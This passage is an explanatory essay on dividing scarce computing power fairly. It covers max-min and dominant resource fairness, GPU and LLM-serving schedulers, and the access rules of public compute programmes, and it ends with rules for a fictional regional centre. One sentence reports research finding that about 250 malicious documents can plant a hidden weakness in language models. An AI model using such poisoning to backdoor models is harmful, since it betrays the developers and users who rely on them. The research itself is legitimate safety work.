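Other critics say that nobody can calculate the strength of a claim, such as how much more an arm should count than a finger, or a thesis deadline than a grant deadline. Sharadin answers that the formula needs only the ratios between the strengths of claims, which are sometimes obvious, and that any plausible rule for dividing things between unequal claims will need them too. Piller suggests that where people can agree only on a rough range, they draw a number from it at random and use it to set the chances.

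### Three ways to divide 1,000 hours

Suppose three university labs share a cluster with 1,000 GPU-hours available next month. The linguistics lab wants 200 hours, the physics lab 500 and the medical lab 900, which makes 1,600 in all.

An equal split gives each lab 333 hours. Linguistics can use only 200 of them, so 133 go unused while the other labs need more. *DeepShare* (2026) notes that operators commonly divide GPU clusters into fixed quotas, which are predictable but make it hard for one group to use what another leaves idle.

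Dividing compute in proportion to requests gives every lab the same fraction of what it asked for, here 1,000 ÷ 1,600, or 62.5 per cent.

Max-min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than they asked for. For the three labs it works like this:

1. Offer each lab an equal share of 333 hours.
2. Linguistics takes 200 and gives back 133.
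3. Divide the 133 equally between physics and medicine, which brings each of them to 400.

Now suppose that the medical lab doubles its request to 1,800 hours, although its work hasn't changed.

| Rule | Linguistics | Physics | Medicine | Medicine after doubling its request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 333 (uses 200) | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| In proportion to requests | 125 | 312.5 | 562.5 | 720 |
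| Max-min | 200 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Only proportional division rewards the exaggeration. Medicine gains 157.5 hours, while linguistics falls to 80 and physics to 200. If all three labs double their requests, their shares stay the same, so an honest lab has to exaggerate just to keep its share when the others do. Under max-min, a request only limits how much a lab can receive, so medicine, which already receives less than it requested, gains nothing by asking for more.

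Proportional division resembles Broome's rule, but it is based on requests, which show how much people want and may have little to do with what others owe them. Whether Broome's theory supports max-min depends on what the labs have a claim to, which, as Piller notes, the theory doesn't settle. If each lab has an equal claim to the cluster, max-min fits well, since the linguistics lab gives up only what it cannot use. If the labs instead have equal claims to finish their projects, it might be fair to complete the same 62.5 per cent of each project.

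Equal claims are the better basis for dividing a cluster among colleagues who share it. Nobody promised the medical lab enough compute for its project, however large, and planning a bigger project should not give a lab a stronger claim.

### Dominant resource fairness

Max-min fairness divides one resource, but a computing job needs several, including processors and memory. A user with few processors and most of the memory might have more or less than a fair share, depending on how one weighs processors against memory.

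*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a way to extend max-min to this case. The paper shows that the simplest method, adding up each user's shares of everything and making the totals equal, can leave someone worse off than having their own machines. Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 2 processors and 2 GB, and each of Ben's needs 1 processor and 2 GB. With equal totals, Ana can run 15 tasks and Ben 20. Ana then has 43 per cent of both the processors and the memory, so she would do better with half the cluster to herself.

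A user's dominant resource is the one they have the largest share of. Dominant resource fairness (DRF) applies max-min to users' shares of their dominant resources. The original example is a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Maya's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Pete's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

One of Maya's tasks takes 1/9 of the processors and 4/18, or 2/9, of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. One of Pete's tasks takes 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his dominant resource is processors. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next, always starts a task for whoever has the smaller dominant share. Both start with nothing, so it can begin with either.

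| Next task | Maya's dominant share | Pete's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete | 0 | 33% | 6 | 17 GB |
| Maya | 22% | 33% | 5 | 13 GB |
| Maya | 44% | 33% | 4 | 9 GB |
| Pete | 44% | 67% | 1 | 8 GB |
| Maya | 67% | 67% | 0 | 4 GB |

Maya ends up with 3 processors and 12 GB, and Pete with 6 processors and 2 GB. Algebra gives the same answer. If Maya runs x tasks and Pete runs y, their dominant shares are equal when 2x/9 = 3y/9, and every processor is in use when x + 3y = 9. Solving both equations gives x = 3 and y = 2.

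DRF has four properties that are useful for judging any rule. The first is an incentive to share, which means no user would do better with a private cluster containing an equal share of each resource. Half of this cluster is 4.5 processors and 9 GB. Even if users could run fractions of tasks, Maya could run only 2.25 tasks on her half and Pete only 1.5 on his, compared with the 3 and 2 they get by sharing.

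Nobody can gain by lying about their needs, either. Suppose Pete claims to need 4 processors per task. DRF would still give him 6 processors, but only 1.5 GB of memory, so he could run 1.5 tasks instead of 2. This matters because people do cheat. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing useful just to keep the machines busy.

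The division is also envy-free, meaning that no user would prefer another's allocation to their own. Maya could run only half a task with Pete's 2 GB, and Pete could run only one task with Maya's 3 processors.

Lastly, the scheduler wastes nothing, in the sense that it could not give anyone more resources they can use without taking some from someone else. The 4 GB left over does not count as waste because neither user can run another task without a processor.

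Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with an ideal market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and can trade. The market would use all the memory and all the processors, with Maya running about 4.1 tasks and Pete 1.6. But Pete could increase his to 1.8 by pretending that each task needs 2 GB. So although equal budgets stop the rich from outbidding the poor, users can still gain by lying. DRF's guarantees are also limited, because they assume that users' needs stay the same over time.

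### Sharing clusters of GPUs

Training a model can occupy GPUs for days, so an equal share at any one moment is a poor measure of fairness. *Themis* (Mahajan, Singhvi and colleagues, 2019) reports a median task time of 3.75 hours in records from an internet company's cluster with more than 5,000 users. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) hands out machines as tasks finish, so someone who arrives late can wait a long time.

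It also matters which machines the GPUs are in. Suppose two users each need four GPUs that exchange data constantly, and the cluster has two machines with four GPUs each. DRF could give each user two GPUs in each machine. Their shares would be equal, but both users' jobs would run more slowly than if each user had one whole machine.

The incentive to share mattered in practice to the people who ran such clusters. One operator told Mahajan and colleagues that there were always people who ignored guidance to "play nice" and took over the capacity. Another said that frustrated groups often tried to buy their own hardware, and that some succeeded.

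Mahajan and colleagues therefore measure fairness by when a user's work finishes:

ρ = time to finish on the shared cluster ÷ time to finish on a private cluster 1/N the size

If N users share a cluster, ρ is the time a project takes on the shared cluster divided by the time it would take on a private 1/N of it. For example, with four users, a project might take 12 days on a private quarter of the cluster. If it finishes in 9 days on the shared cluster, ρ is 0.75 and sharing has helped. If it takes 15 days, ρ is 1.25 and the user would have been better off with the private quarter.

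Mahajan and colleagues' scheduler, Themis, lends GPUs for fixed periods and offers those that come free to the users who are furthest behind. Those users' programs then bid in an auction designed to encourage truthful bids. In a replay of a large company's past workload, Themis was more than 2.25 times as fair as the best existing schedulers and used the cluster 5 to 250 per cent more efficiently. The wide range suggests that the efficiency gain depends heavily on which scheduler Themis replaces.

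Clusters with both old and new chips are harder to share. Suppose a cluster has one of each. Ann's program runs four times as fast on the new chip as on the old one, and Bob's runs twice as fast. To get the most work done, the scheduler should give Ann the new chip, which makes their total output 4 + 1 = 5. But Bob gets only 1, less than the 1.5 he would get from half the time on each chip, so he would rather not share. He could also falsely claim that his program runs five times as fast on the new chip. The scheduler would then give him that chip, doubling his output to 2 and leaving Ann with 1.

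*Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2024) finds that this conflict is general, because a scheduler that pursues the highest efficiency can't also guarantee an incentive to share, no envy and no gain from lying. DRF avoids part of the problem because it divides resources that can't replace each other, such as memory and processors, whereas an old GPU can often do a new one's work more slowly. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (2020) cites a proof that when resources are interchangeable, no fair-sharing rule can avoid waste, give users an incentive to share and prevent them from gaining by lying. The paper's own scheduler, Gavel, keeps the incentive to share, but the paper leaves the problem of lying to future work. That choice is sensible for a company that can measure how fast its employees' programs run, but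 riskier for a cluster whose users are strangers.

Similar problems arise when many people use a finished model at once. The scheduler in *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) favours requests from customers who are below their fair share, so that a very busy customer can't delay the others. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) instead lets an operator choose how unequally the requests in a batch may use resources, and proves how much each choice can reduce efficiency in the worst case.

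Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, apply the idea to software agents, which may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. Small delays add up, so treating each call fairly does not ensure that each agent is treated fairly. Their measure compares an agent's progress with what an equal share of the hardware would have allowed. Suppose four tasks share one server throughout, and one of them would take 10 minutes alone. With an equal share, it should take 40 minutes, so if it takes 60, its score is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

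The scheduler Duru gives priority to agents that have fallen behind. In tests on records of real agents' work, where a higher score meant worse treatment, Duru cut the score exceeded by only the worst-treated 1 per cent. The average cut was 44.4 per cent. Duru did 91.8 to 127.4 per cent as much work as the best existing systems, so fairer scheduling slowed work only slightly at worst and sometimes sped it up.

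### A lottery with an adjustable weight

Park and Kim (2026), in *Computable Fairness*, propose dividing compute by probability. Each user has a score, zᵢ, for their contribution, and their share or chance of getting the resource is:

Pᵢ = e^(βzᵢ) ÷ Σe^(βz)

The operator sets β to control how much the scores matter. When β is zero, every user has the same chance, and when it is very high, the user with the best score gets nearly everything. A cap limits any one user's share, and software lowers β whenever a user's recent share exceeds a target.

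The formula has an interesting connection to the dispute between Broome and Hooker. If each score is the natural logarithm of the strength of a claim, the formula becomes:

Pᵢ = Sᵢ^β ÷ ΣS^β

When β is 1, this is Broome's weighted lottery. As β rises, it approaches Hooker's rule that the strongest claim should win. If one claim is twice as strong as another, its chance of winning is 50 per cent when β is 0, 67 per cent when β is 1 and 89 per cent when β is 3. Whoever sets β would therefore be making a moral choice about how much a claim's strength should count.

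Park and Kim simulated 1,000 customers through a surge in demand, a loss of capacity and a period when the top customer had an inflated score. They compared their method with taking turns and with a greedy rule that always serves the waiting customer with the highest score.

| Method | Jobs finished per step | Average delay, in steps | Highest share of one customer | Time above the target share |
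|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 3.00 | 229 | 53% | 4.5% |
| Highest score first | 3.23 | 41 | 47% | 10.9% |
| Park and Kim's method | 3.23 | 66 | 36% | 1.3% |

Park and Kim's method kept any one customer from dominating without reducing the number of finished jobs, although the average job took 60 per cent longer than under the greedy rule. They acknowledge that the simulation is much simpler than a real cluster and that they did not compare their method with max-min or DRF. The comparison also somewhat favours their method, since neither of the other methods tested was designed to limit the largest share.

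More fundamentally, they measure fairness by how evenly the method spreads compute, but Broome would call an even spread unfair if some people had stronger claims than others. The scores don't fix this, because a student who urgently needs compute may have contributed very little.

### What the formulas leave open

Das (2022) says in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that research on fair division usually gives all applicants equal priority. In practice, much of the disagreement is about who should have priority and why.

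Somebody first has to decide who counts as a separate applicant. Suppose the medical lab registers as two labs that want 450 hours each. Max-min then gives linguistics 200 hours and the other three applicants 267 each, so medicine gets 533 hours instead of 400. Max-min stops applicants from gaining by exaggerating a request, but not by posing as several applicants. Lee and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving each task one share, which the task's agents divide among themselves. An agent can't get a larger share by creating helpers, but a user who starts ten separate tasks still gets ten shares.

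Lee and colleagues' rule gives each task a claim to compute, whereas a university might prefer to give claims to people or departments. Disagreement over who has a claim is wider outside the university. A defender of markets would include only people with a contract, while an egalitarian might include everyone on Earth.

*Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) applies Broome's rule to a small quantum computer that SURF, a Dutch computing cooperative for research and education, planned to host in 2026. It concludes that the law, including contracts, partly settles who has a claim and how strong it is. Within those limits, the host has to consult the people affected and then decide according to its own values. This procedure is reasonable, but a host with poor values could follow it and still treat people unfairly.

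Theories of justice differ on what makes one person's claim stronger than another's. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) sets out several of these theories as rules for allocation, including equality, sufficiency, priority for the worst off, and desert. Under desert, people should receive more if they have, for example, contributed more or worked harder.

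Weighted max-min can turn a judgement that some labs have a stronger claim to the cluster into hours. It gives each lab a weight, offers hours in proportion to the weights, and redistributes any hours a lab doesn't want. For example, if physics paid three-fifths of the cluster's cost and the other labs paid a fifth each, physics could get three times the weight of each other lab. A medical lab could get the same weighting if the university decided that medical research should count three times as much as other work.

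| Basis for the weights | Linguistics | Physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal claims | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Contribution to the cost (1 : 3 : 1) | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Purpose of the work (1 : 1 : 3) | 200 | 200 | 600 |

Physics gets between 200 and 500 hours under the same formula, depending on the outcome of an argument that the formula doesn't resolve. Linguistics has much less reason to care about the argument because it gets everything it asked for either way. Cloud companies mostly settle the argument with money, selling tiers of service that range from reserved capacity to cheap processing that customers may have to wait for.

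The purpose of the work may not affect a claim to compute at all. If a medical project could save lives, that is an excellent reason to give it more hours, but it doesn't mean the researchers are owed those hours. On Broome's account, the university would be letting a good result outweigh fairness, and it should admit this to the physicists instead of calling the division fair. But if the university has promised treatment to particular patients, those patients have a claim of their own.

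An operator can also hide a moral judgement in the arithmetic of an allocation rule. *Techno/Ecofeminism in Action*, by Vargas-Solar, Zechinelli-Martini and colleagues, chooses machines for a job by a "fairness index", a weighted sum of nine scores that include local control of data, carbon emissions and cost. In its worked example, control of data has four times the weight of the number of GPU cores. But the score for control is 0.7 and the number of cores is 8, so control adds only 0.14 to the index while the cores add 0.4. The example also adds the scores for carbon and cost instead of subtracting them, so if higher scores mean more pollution and expense, a dirtier and more expensive machine would get a higher fairness index. People affected by such an index should be able to see the scores as well as the weights.

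### Local justice

The political scientist Jon Elster studied how institutions divide scarce goods in *Local Justice* (1992). The title refers to a particular institution's decisions about a particular good, such as kidneys or school places, rather than to a theory of justice for a whole society. Das wants designers of allocation software to learn from this work, and lists principles that such institutions have used, including need, waiting time, status, influence and lotteries.

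Das distinguishes three principles that people easily confuse. An institution can help whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will gain the most. Suppose a grant of compute would let the linguistics lab publish two papers a year instead of one, the physics lab seven instead of three, and the medical lab ten instead of nine. The grant would go to linguistics under the first principle, medicine under the second, and physics under the third. Das reports that transplant services often put the sickest patients first, whereas army doctors treat those who will benefit most.

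Institutions often mix these principles. Grand Valley State University, for example, restricts its cluster to certain people, which is a rule about status, but it also caps each user's share and makes exceptions for critical work. A mixture can be better than any single principle, since a queue alone ignores urgency and a rule based on urgency alone rewards people who call everything urgent. But the institution should say which principle takes priority when they conflict.

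Mixing principles also gives users more to lie about. DRF stops users from gaining by misstating their memory needs, but it doesn't stop them from gaining by exaggerating how urgent or important their work is. Das describes research on using after-the-fact audits to encourage honesty. A cluster's operators could check a sample of projects each year and lower the priority of users whose supposedly urgent work turned out to be routine.

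Das, following Elster, warns that decisions that are fair individually can add up to an injustice. A young researcher might find that her university has no cluster, that a national centre prefers people with a record of publications, and that a company's grants go to projects closer to its products. Each institution could defend its rule, yet she would have no compute, and none of them would know that the others had turned her down. Institutions could at least ask applicants what other compute they have and reserve some hours for people who have none.

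## How public computing centres turn principles into access rules

A public computing centre may aim to allocate computing power by need, merit or equal shares, and it puts that principle into practice through application forms, deadlines and sometimes refusals. The people who write its rules have to decide who may apply, who reviews applications and what rejected applicants can do next.

### SURF's quantum computer

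Lane and colleagues worked through these decisions for SURF's quantum computer. It was to have only 16 qubits, the units in which a quantum computer holds information, and SURF planned to connect it to Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer. In their six-step method, the host finds out what the law requires, identifies the choices that remain, writes down its values, looks for conflicts among them, discusses those conflicts with the people affected, and turns the results into recommendations. If conflicts remain after the discussion, the host returns to the third step.

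The main law is a 2021 European Union regulation on EuroHPC, a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies that buys supercomputers. EuroHPC owns the quantum computer and controls half of its time. That half is free for civilian research in the EU, provided users publish openly. Small and medium-sized firms may apply however they are funded, but larger companies need backing from certain EU grants. EuroHPC may sell up to 20 per cent of its half, equal to 10 per cent of the machine's total time, to commercial users, who do not have to wait for peer review.

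SURF and its Dutch, Belgian and French partners have more freedom with the other half. For example, they can decide how much time to sell, though Lane and colleagues advise against admitting users from outside Europe whom EuroHPC would refuse.

SURF already had a list of values for digital education and research: autonomy, justice and humanity. Autonomy could mean keeping European technology independent, while justice and humanity are reasons to share the machine with researchers abroad. Justice is also a reason not to choose projects on scientific merit alone, because that would help people who already have the most knowledge and equipment. Publishing who uses the machine would make SURF more accountable but could expose confidential work. Even humanity alone can support opposing choices, because computing time spent looking for a new drug can't be used for exploratory research that might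 do more good later.

These values are worded so broadly that they could justify almost any rule, so the list of conflicts is more useful than the list of values. The list of conflicts is also incomplete, because Lane and colleagues considered only SURF's values. The partners could try to agree on common values, or they could divide their half and each apply their own.

### What the workshop left unsettled

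SURF held a workshop on these conflicts in February 2025, with people from SURF, Dutch and Belgian research institutions, a Dutch government inspectorate and a centre that studies quantum technology and society. The participant list includes no companies, although commercial access was one of the main topics. Participants could only advise, because SURF and its partners would make the decision.

They found ways around some of the conflicts. SURF could admit foreign researchers through calls for proposals on problems that matter in the region, or favour those who contribute open-source software. It could also train newcomers while the technology is immature and give more weight to scientific excellence later. They also suggested reserving the newest equipment for the best research and opening older versions to the public. These compromises are sensible, but under the last one newcomers would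 always learn on older equipment.

Participants disagreed more about selling time. Many would sell it only if the income helped users who could not pay, which is close to Rawls's idea that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Others wanted SURF and its partners to earn as much as they could while quantum computers were scarce.

One suggestion was to start with companies' non-profit research and development, but nobody had a definition that applicants couldn't exploit. For example, a firm that tunes a delivery-planning program for one paying customer could call the work an experiment, and that might be accurate.

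Enforcing the permitted uses was harder still. An operator can't watch a quantum computation without disrupting it, and participants thought that making users hand over their code would be too paternalistic. They suggested asking for a detailed plan instead. Lane and colleagues say this would cope with the problem rather than solve it, which seems right, since anyone planning to misuse the machine can write a plausible plan. A better suggestion was to have an expert panel check whether a project needs a quantum computer, because the panel could also help honest applicants improve their work. The operator of an ordinary cluster can at least see which programs run and for how long, but would have the same trouble defining research.

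Lane and colleagues leave open what recourse people should have if the policy overlooks them. This is a serious gap, because the right to appeal is one of the four conditions in Daniels and Sabin's account of fair refusals.

### Who may apply and who judges

Larger programmes have already had to settle these questions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, which allocates time on academic supercomputers. It also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a newer programme that combines public machines with donations from companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules of NAIRR's pilot. In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles applications for the AI Research Resource. UKRI's *AI open access call* sets out the rules for a round that closed in July 2026.

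| | ACCESS | NAIRR pilot | UK open access call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lead a project | Researchers and teachers at US organisations, from graduate students upwards | Researchers and teachers at eligible US organisations, for work involving AI | Researchers and developers at UK organisations; academics must be lecturers or above |
| Who judges | Volunteer experts, for larger requests | At least two reviewers, then a committee that matches projects to machines | Other applicants |
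| Main criteria | Methods, research plan, efficiency, fit with any grant | Fit with priorities, readiness, feasibility, need, the team's experience | Fit with priorities, ambition, earlier use of GPUs, ethics |
| If demand exceeds supply | A formula cuts large awards more than small ones | The committee reduces awards or offers other machines | The best proposals come first, with a lottery where needed |

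ACCESS requires more paperwork for larger requests. The smallest projects need only an abstract, the next size up needs one page, and the size after that needs three to five. The largest requests go to a panel that meets twice a year. Its members judge each proposal without considering how much computing time is available, and staff make any cuts afterwards. This keeps a shortage from distorting the reviews, but the formula for the cuts gives priority to projects with NSF grants, so projects that already have this funding also get more computing time.

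Since 2025, ACCESS has excluded people without an institutional affiliation, such as retired and self-employed researchers, following new NSF guidance on research security. Security is an important aim, but a milder rule could let a university vouch for a retired researcher, so this exclusion looks doubtful under the third question of the proportionality test.

Every provider of machines, including companies, is represented on NAIRR's matching committee. Applicants who want only public machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. In January 2026 the cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia were all paused, which shows the risk of relying on donations to run a public programme.

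British applicants review up to five of their competitors' proposals, which gives them a reason to mark those proposals down. UKRI therefore sorts people into pools, each with its own supply of GPU-hours, so that a reviewer's scores don't affect the ranking of her own proposal. It also rejects the proposals of people who misuse the system. The reviews place each proposal in one of three tiers. Top-tier proposals have priority, with partial randomisation if there aren't enough GPU-hours for all of them. Middle-tier proposals may then enter a draw for what remains. UKRI and the responsible government department make the final decision.

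ACCESS gives applicants four weeks to appeal against a reduced award, but anyone it rejects outright must revise the request and wait for the next round. The same reviewers hear the appeal if possible, which is quick but relies on them to find their own mistakes. The British and NAIRR guidance describes no appeal. UKRI sends applicants their reviewers' comments, and UKRI's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* recommends that reviewers write at least 250 words on each proposal.

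### Europe, India and California

EuroHPC leaves part of the choice of who gets access to national governments and their partners, as with SURF's machine. EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 was about €7 billion, according to Nagar and Eaves (2025) in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*. Europe planned to have 15 AI Factories by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. The AI Factories combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry as well as researchers, but a company that keeps the profits has a weaker case for free public compute than a researcher who publishes everything.

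India's plan for 38,000 public chips mainly subsidises the price of using them. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) describes a market-based scheme open to companies, start-ups and universities, with government oversight and a ban on resale. A subsidy lets users decide how much an hour of computing is worth to them, but it doesn't help a student who can't pay the rest of the price. Officials and experts told Davies and Vipra that India was finding it hard to set access criteria and distribute the chips fairly.

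Gill and Dhar, in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, point out that chips in Hyderabad do little for a researcher in Accra without agreed rules for access and scheduling. They cite particle physics, where a shared grid connects 170 computing centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. Those scientists work on a few common experiments, though, so they have less to disagree about than unconnected researchers with rival projects.

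California has made less progress. Its SB 53, the law that also regulates frontier developers, proposed a public cluster called CalCompute for researchers and start-ups. When Nagar and Eaves examined the bill in August 2025, it gave no specifics and only set up a commission to study the idea.

### Capacity and demand

The main British machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). NAIRR provided slightly less in total in 2025, about 5,000 H100-equivalents by Nagar and Eaves's estimate. Each is about 0.3 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

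Running without a break, Isambard-AI could supply:

5,444 × 24 × 365 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year, so the average project received at most about 48,000 GPU-hours. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for access was oversubscribed, but gives no success rate. The open access call offered up to 8 million hours in awards of between 50,000 and 1.4 million, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

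The latest comparable figures for ACCESS show much less scarcity. In one round, ACCESS (2024) gave 90 large projects nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors and more than 4 million GPU-hours. The average project received 90 per cent of what it requested, and some capacity was left over. A month earlier, ACCESS's *Announcements* had reported 91 large requests in the previous round. If that was the same round, nearly every applicant received some computing time. But these figures exclude researchers who didn't apply because they expected a refusal or couldn't spare a month to write a proposal.

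NSF said in September 2026 that the NAIRR pilot had supported over 800 research projects since 2024, but did not say how many had applied. NSF is now spending $35 million over five years on a permanent operations centre, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* noted that NAIRR itself still had no permanent status in law. The British government has promised £1 billion to expand its public compute twentyfold in five years.

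### Established groups, paperwork and unused hours

The written criteria favour well-known groups, and reviewers may favour them too. UKRI asks for evidence of earlier GPU use, and NAIRR considers the team's experience. Both criteria have a reason, since an inexperienced team can waste a lot of machine time, but they also make it easier for people who have already had compute to get more. Davies and Vipra warn that public programmes can end up serving a small set of researchers and businesses that already know how to use them.

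Both programmes let newcomers gain experience on a smaller scale. According to UKRI, the British Gateway route offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours. NAIRR has start-up projects of up to three months, which it reviews within two weeks. Offering these starter routes is better than dropping the competence test, as long as places on them are easy to get.

Review panels left to themselves also tend to favour smaller requests. Time on the Hubble Space Telescope is scarce in much the same way as time on a supercomputer. The TMT Forum (2015) heard that panels approved only five very large observing programmes in the telescope's first eight rounds, for 4.4 per cent of the time available to outside astronomers. From the ninth round, large programmes had their own supply of time. A computing centre could also reserve time for large projects, so that an ambitious one doesn't always lose to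 several small, safe ones.

The work of applying burdens small teams most. A British applicant with five proposals to review should write at least 1,250 words about other people's projects, whether they want 50,000 hours or 28 times as many. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline, so a small team could lose its chance because of illness or a heavy teaching week.

Companies must also spend their own money. For a feasibility study, the awarded compute can make up at most 70 per cent of a small firm's project costs, so a firm that receives £70,000 worth of compute has to spend £30,000. For a medium-sized firm doing experimental development, which is closer to a product, the limit is 35 per cent, so the firm would have to spend £130,000 to receive the same amount. UKRI applies these limits to comply with British subsidy law. Universities are exempt, but free compute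 is of little use to an academic who can't pay an assistant. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have money for the research.

ACCESS has several rules to limit unused computing time. Small and medium projects get half their allowance at first and the rest after a progress report of up to three pages. Projects lose whatever they haven't used by the end, and large ones that leave a lot unused may get less next time.

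Like monthly computer budgets, these rules can cause a wasteful rush at the end of the period, so rewarding people for returning hours early would be better. A centre that knows its users' habits can also award more hours than it has, as airlines do with seats. If projects use 80 per cent of their awards on average, a centre with 1,000 hours could award 1,250, though it would need a reserve for a year when every project used all its hours.

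### Did access change the research?

Public centres have many success stories. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects on Isambard-AI and says the machine let each team do work they couldn't have done elsewhere. However, the university runs the machine and chose the stories.

The price of the same computing hours elsewhere gives a rough check on whether a project needed free access. One team adapted a weather model to map British air pollution, using eight GPUs for two days. Those 384 GPU-hours would cost about $2,150 at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues used, which the team could probably have found. Another group has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and other languages of Britain. Those hours would cost about $2.8 million at the same rate, so the work very likely depended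 on free access.

A third project found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in language models of widely different sizes. The result is important, but the work might have gone ahead without Isambard-AI, because Anthropic was a partner and had far more compute of its own.

American evidence is similar. Inside Higher Ed reported in 2024 that an Iowa State University project to identify agricultural pests might never have started without NAIRR. NSF planned to evaluate the pilot in the 2026 financial year, partly through interviews and document review. Interviews and documents can show what recipients did, but not what they would have done without the machines.

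The British lottery would make it easier to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, as suggested earlier, because chance decides which of the middle-tier proposals in a draw win. If the losers mostly did the same work on rented chips, the programme saved the winners money but changed little else. One call would include too few projects for a reliable answer, so UKRI would have to combine results from several calls.

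### Rules for a fictional centre

Suppose a region opens the Fenwick Computing Centre, with 1,000 GPUs that supply 8 million GPU-hours a year after maintenance. It divides them like this:

| Purpose | Share | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Small projects, by merit | 30% | 2.4 million |
| Large projects, by merit | 30% | 2.4 million |
| Paid use | 10% | 0.8 million |
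| Reserve for emergencies and appeals | 10% | 0.8 million |

Its rules have nine clauses:

1. Anyone who lives or works in the region may apply for research, teaching or public service if they will publish the results. People without an institution need a sponsor, such as a public library, to confirm who they are. This clause serves equality, because all residents help pay for the centre.
2. Every eligible applicant gets 500 GPU-hours a year in return for half a page of explanation, and the centre replies within two weeks. If more than 3,200 people apply, they get equal smaller amounts. The principle is sufficiency. The clause also limits domination, since the centre may not withdraw these hours from someone who criticises it.
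3. Paid outside reviewers judge larger requests on the quality of the plan, the case for the hours and what would happen without them. Applicants can use their guaranteed hours to show that a method works, so reviewers give no credit for earlier awards. This directs compute to where it will do the most good.
4. If reviewers can't separate the proposals at the cut-off, the centre holds a public draw. This treats equal claims equally, as Broome's theory requires.
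5. Companies that want to keep their results secret pay the market price, and the income pays for staff who help newcomers. The clause combines the market principle that users should bear the cost with priority for the worst off.
6. Projects get half of their hours at the start and the rest after a one-page report. They can return hours without penalty. The aim is to avoid waste.
7. Staff check usage records, but look at code or data only if the records give a specific reason to suspect a serious breach. They can suspend a user at once to prevent harm, and must explain why within a day. This protects liberty by using the milder measure first.
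8. Everyone whom the centre refuses receives the reviewers' comments and the score that would have succeeded. The centre publishes how many people applied and won, by type of institution. This serves accountability, since applicants can't challenge reasons they haven't seen.
9. Applicants have four weeks to appeal against a rejection, a cut or a suspension to a panel outside the centre. The panel corrects factual mistakes, bias and breaches of the rules, and rules on suspensions within five days. This limits domination, because the centre does not have the last word.

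The percentages are the easiest part to dispute. Doubling the guaranteed minimum to 1,000 hours would use another 1.6 million hours, enough for 40 small projects of 40,000 hours each. An egalitarian might accept this, but someone who cared mainly about discoveries would not.

Suppose 100 people each ask for 40,000 hours from the small-project share, which has room for 60 such requests. Reviewers find 45 proposals clearly good enough and 25 clearly too weak, but can't rank the other 30 against each other. Those 30 enter a draw for the last 15 places, so each has a one-in-two chance.

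One of the 30 is Leila, a retired geologist who wants to train a model to find landslides in satellite pictures. ACCESS would have turned her away for having no institution. At Fenwick, her local library sponsored her, and she used her 500 hours to test the method on a single valley. She loses the draw and can't appeal its result. But one reviewer's comments show that they marked her down for having no satellite data, although her proposal listed it. The panel corrects the score, which puts her among the 45 clear winners, and she gets her 40,000 hours from the reserve.
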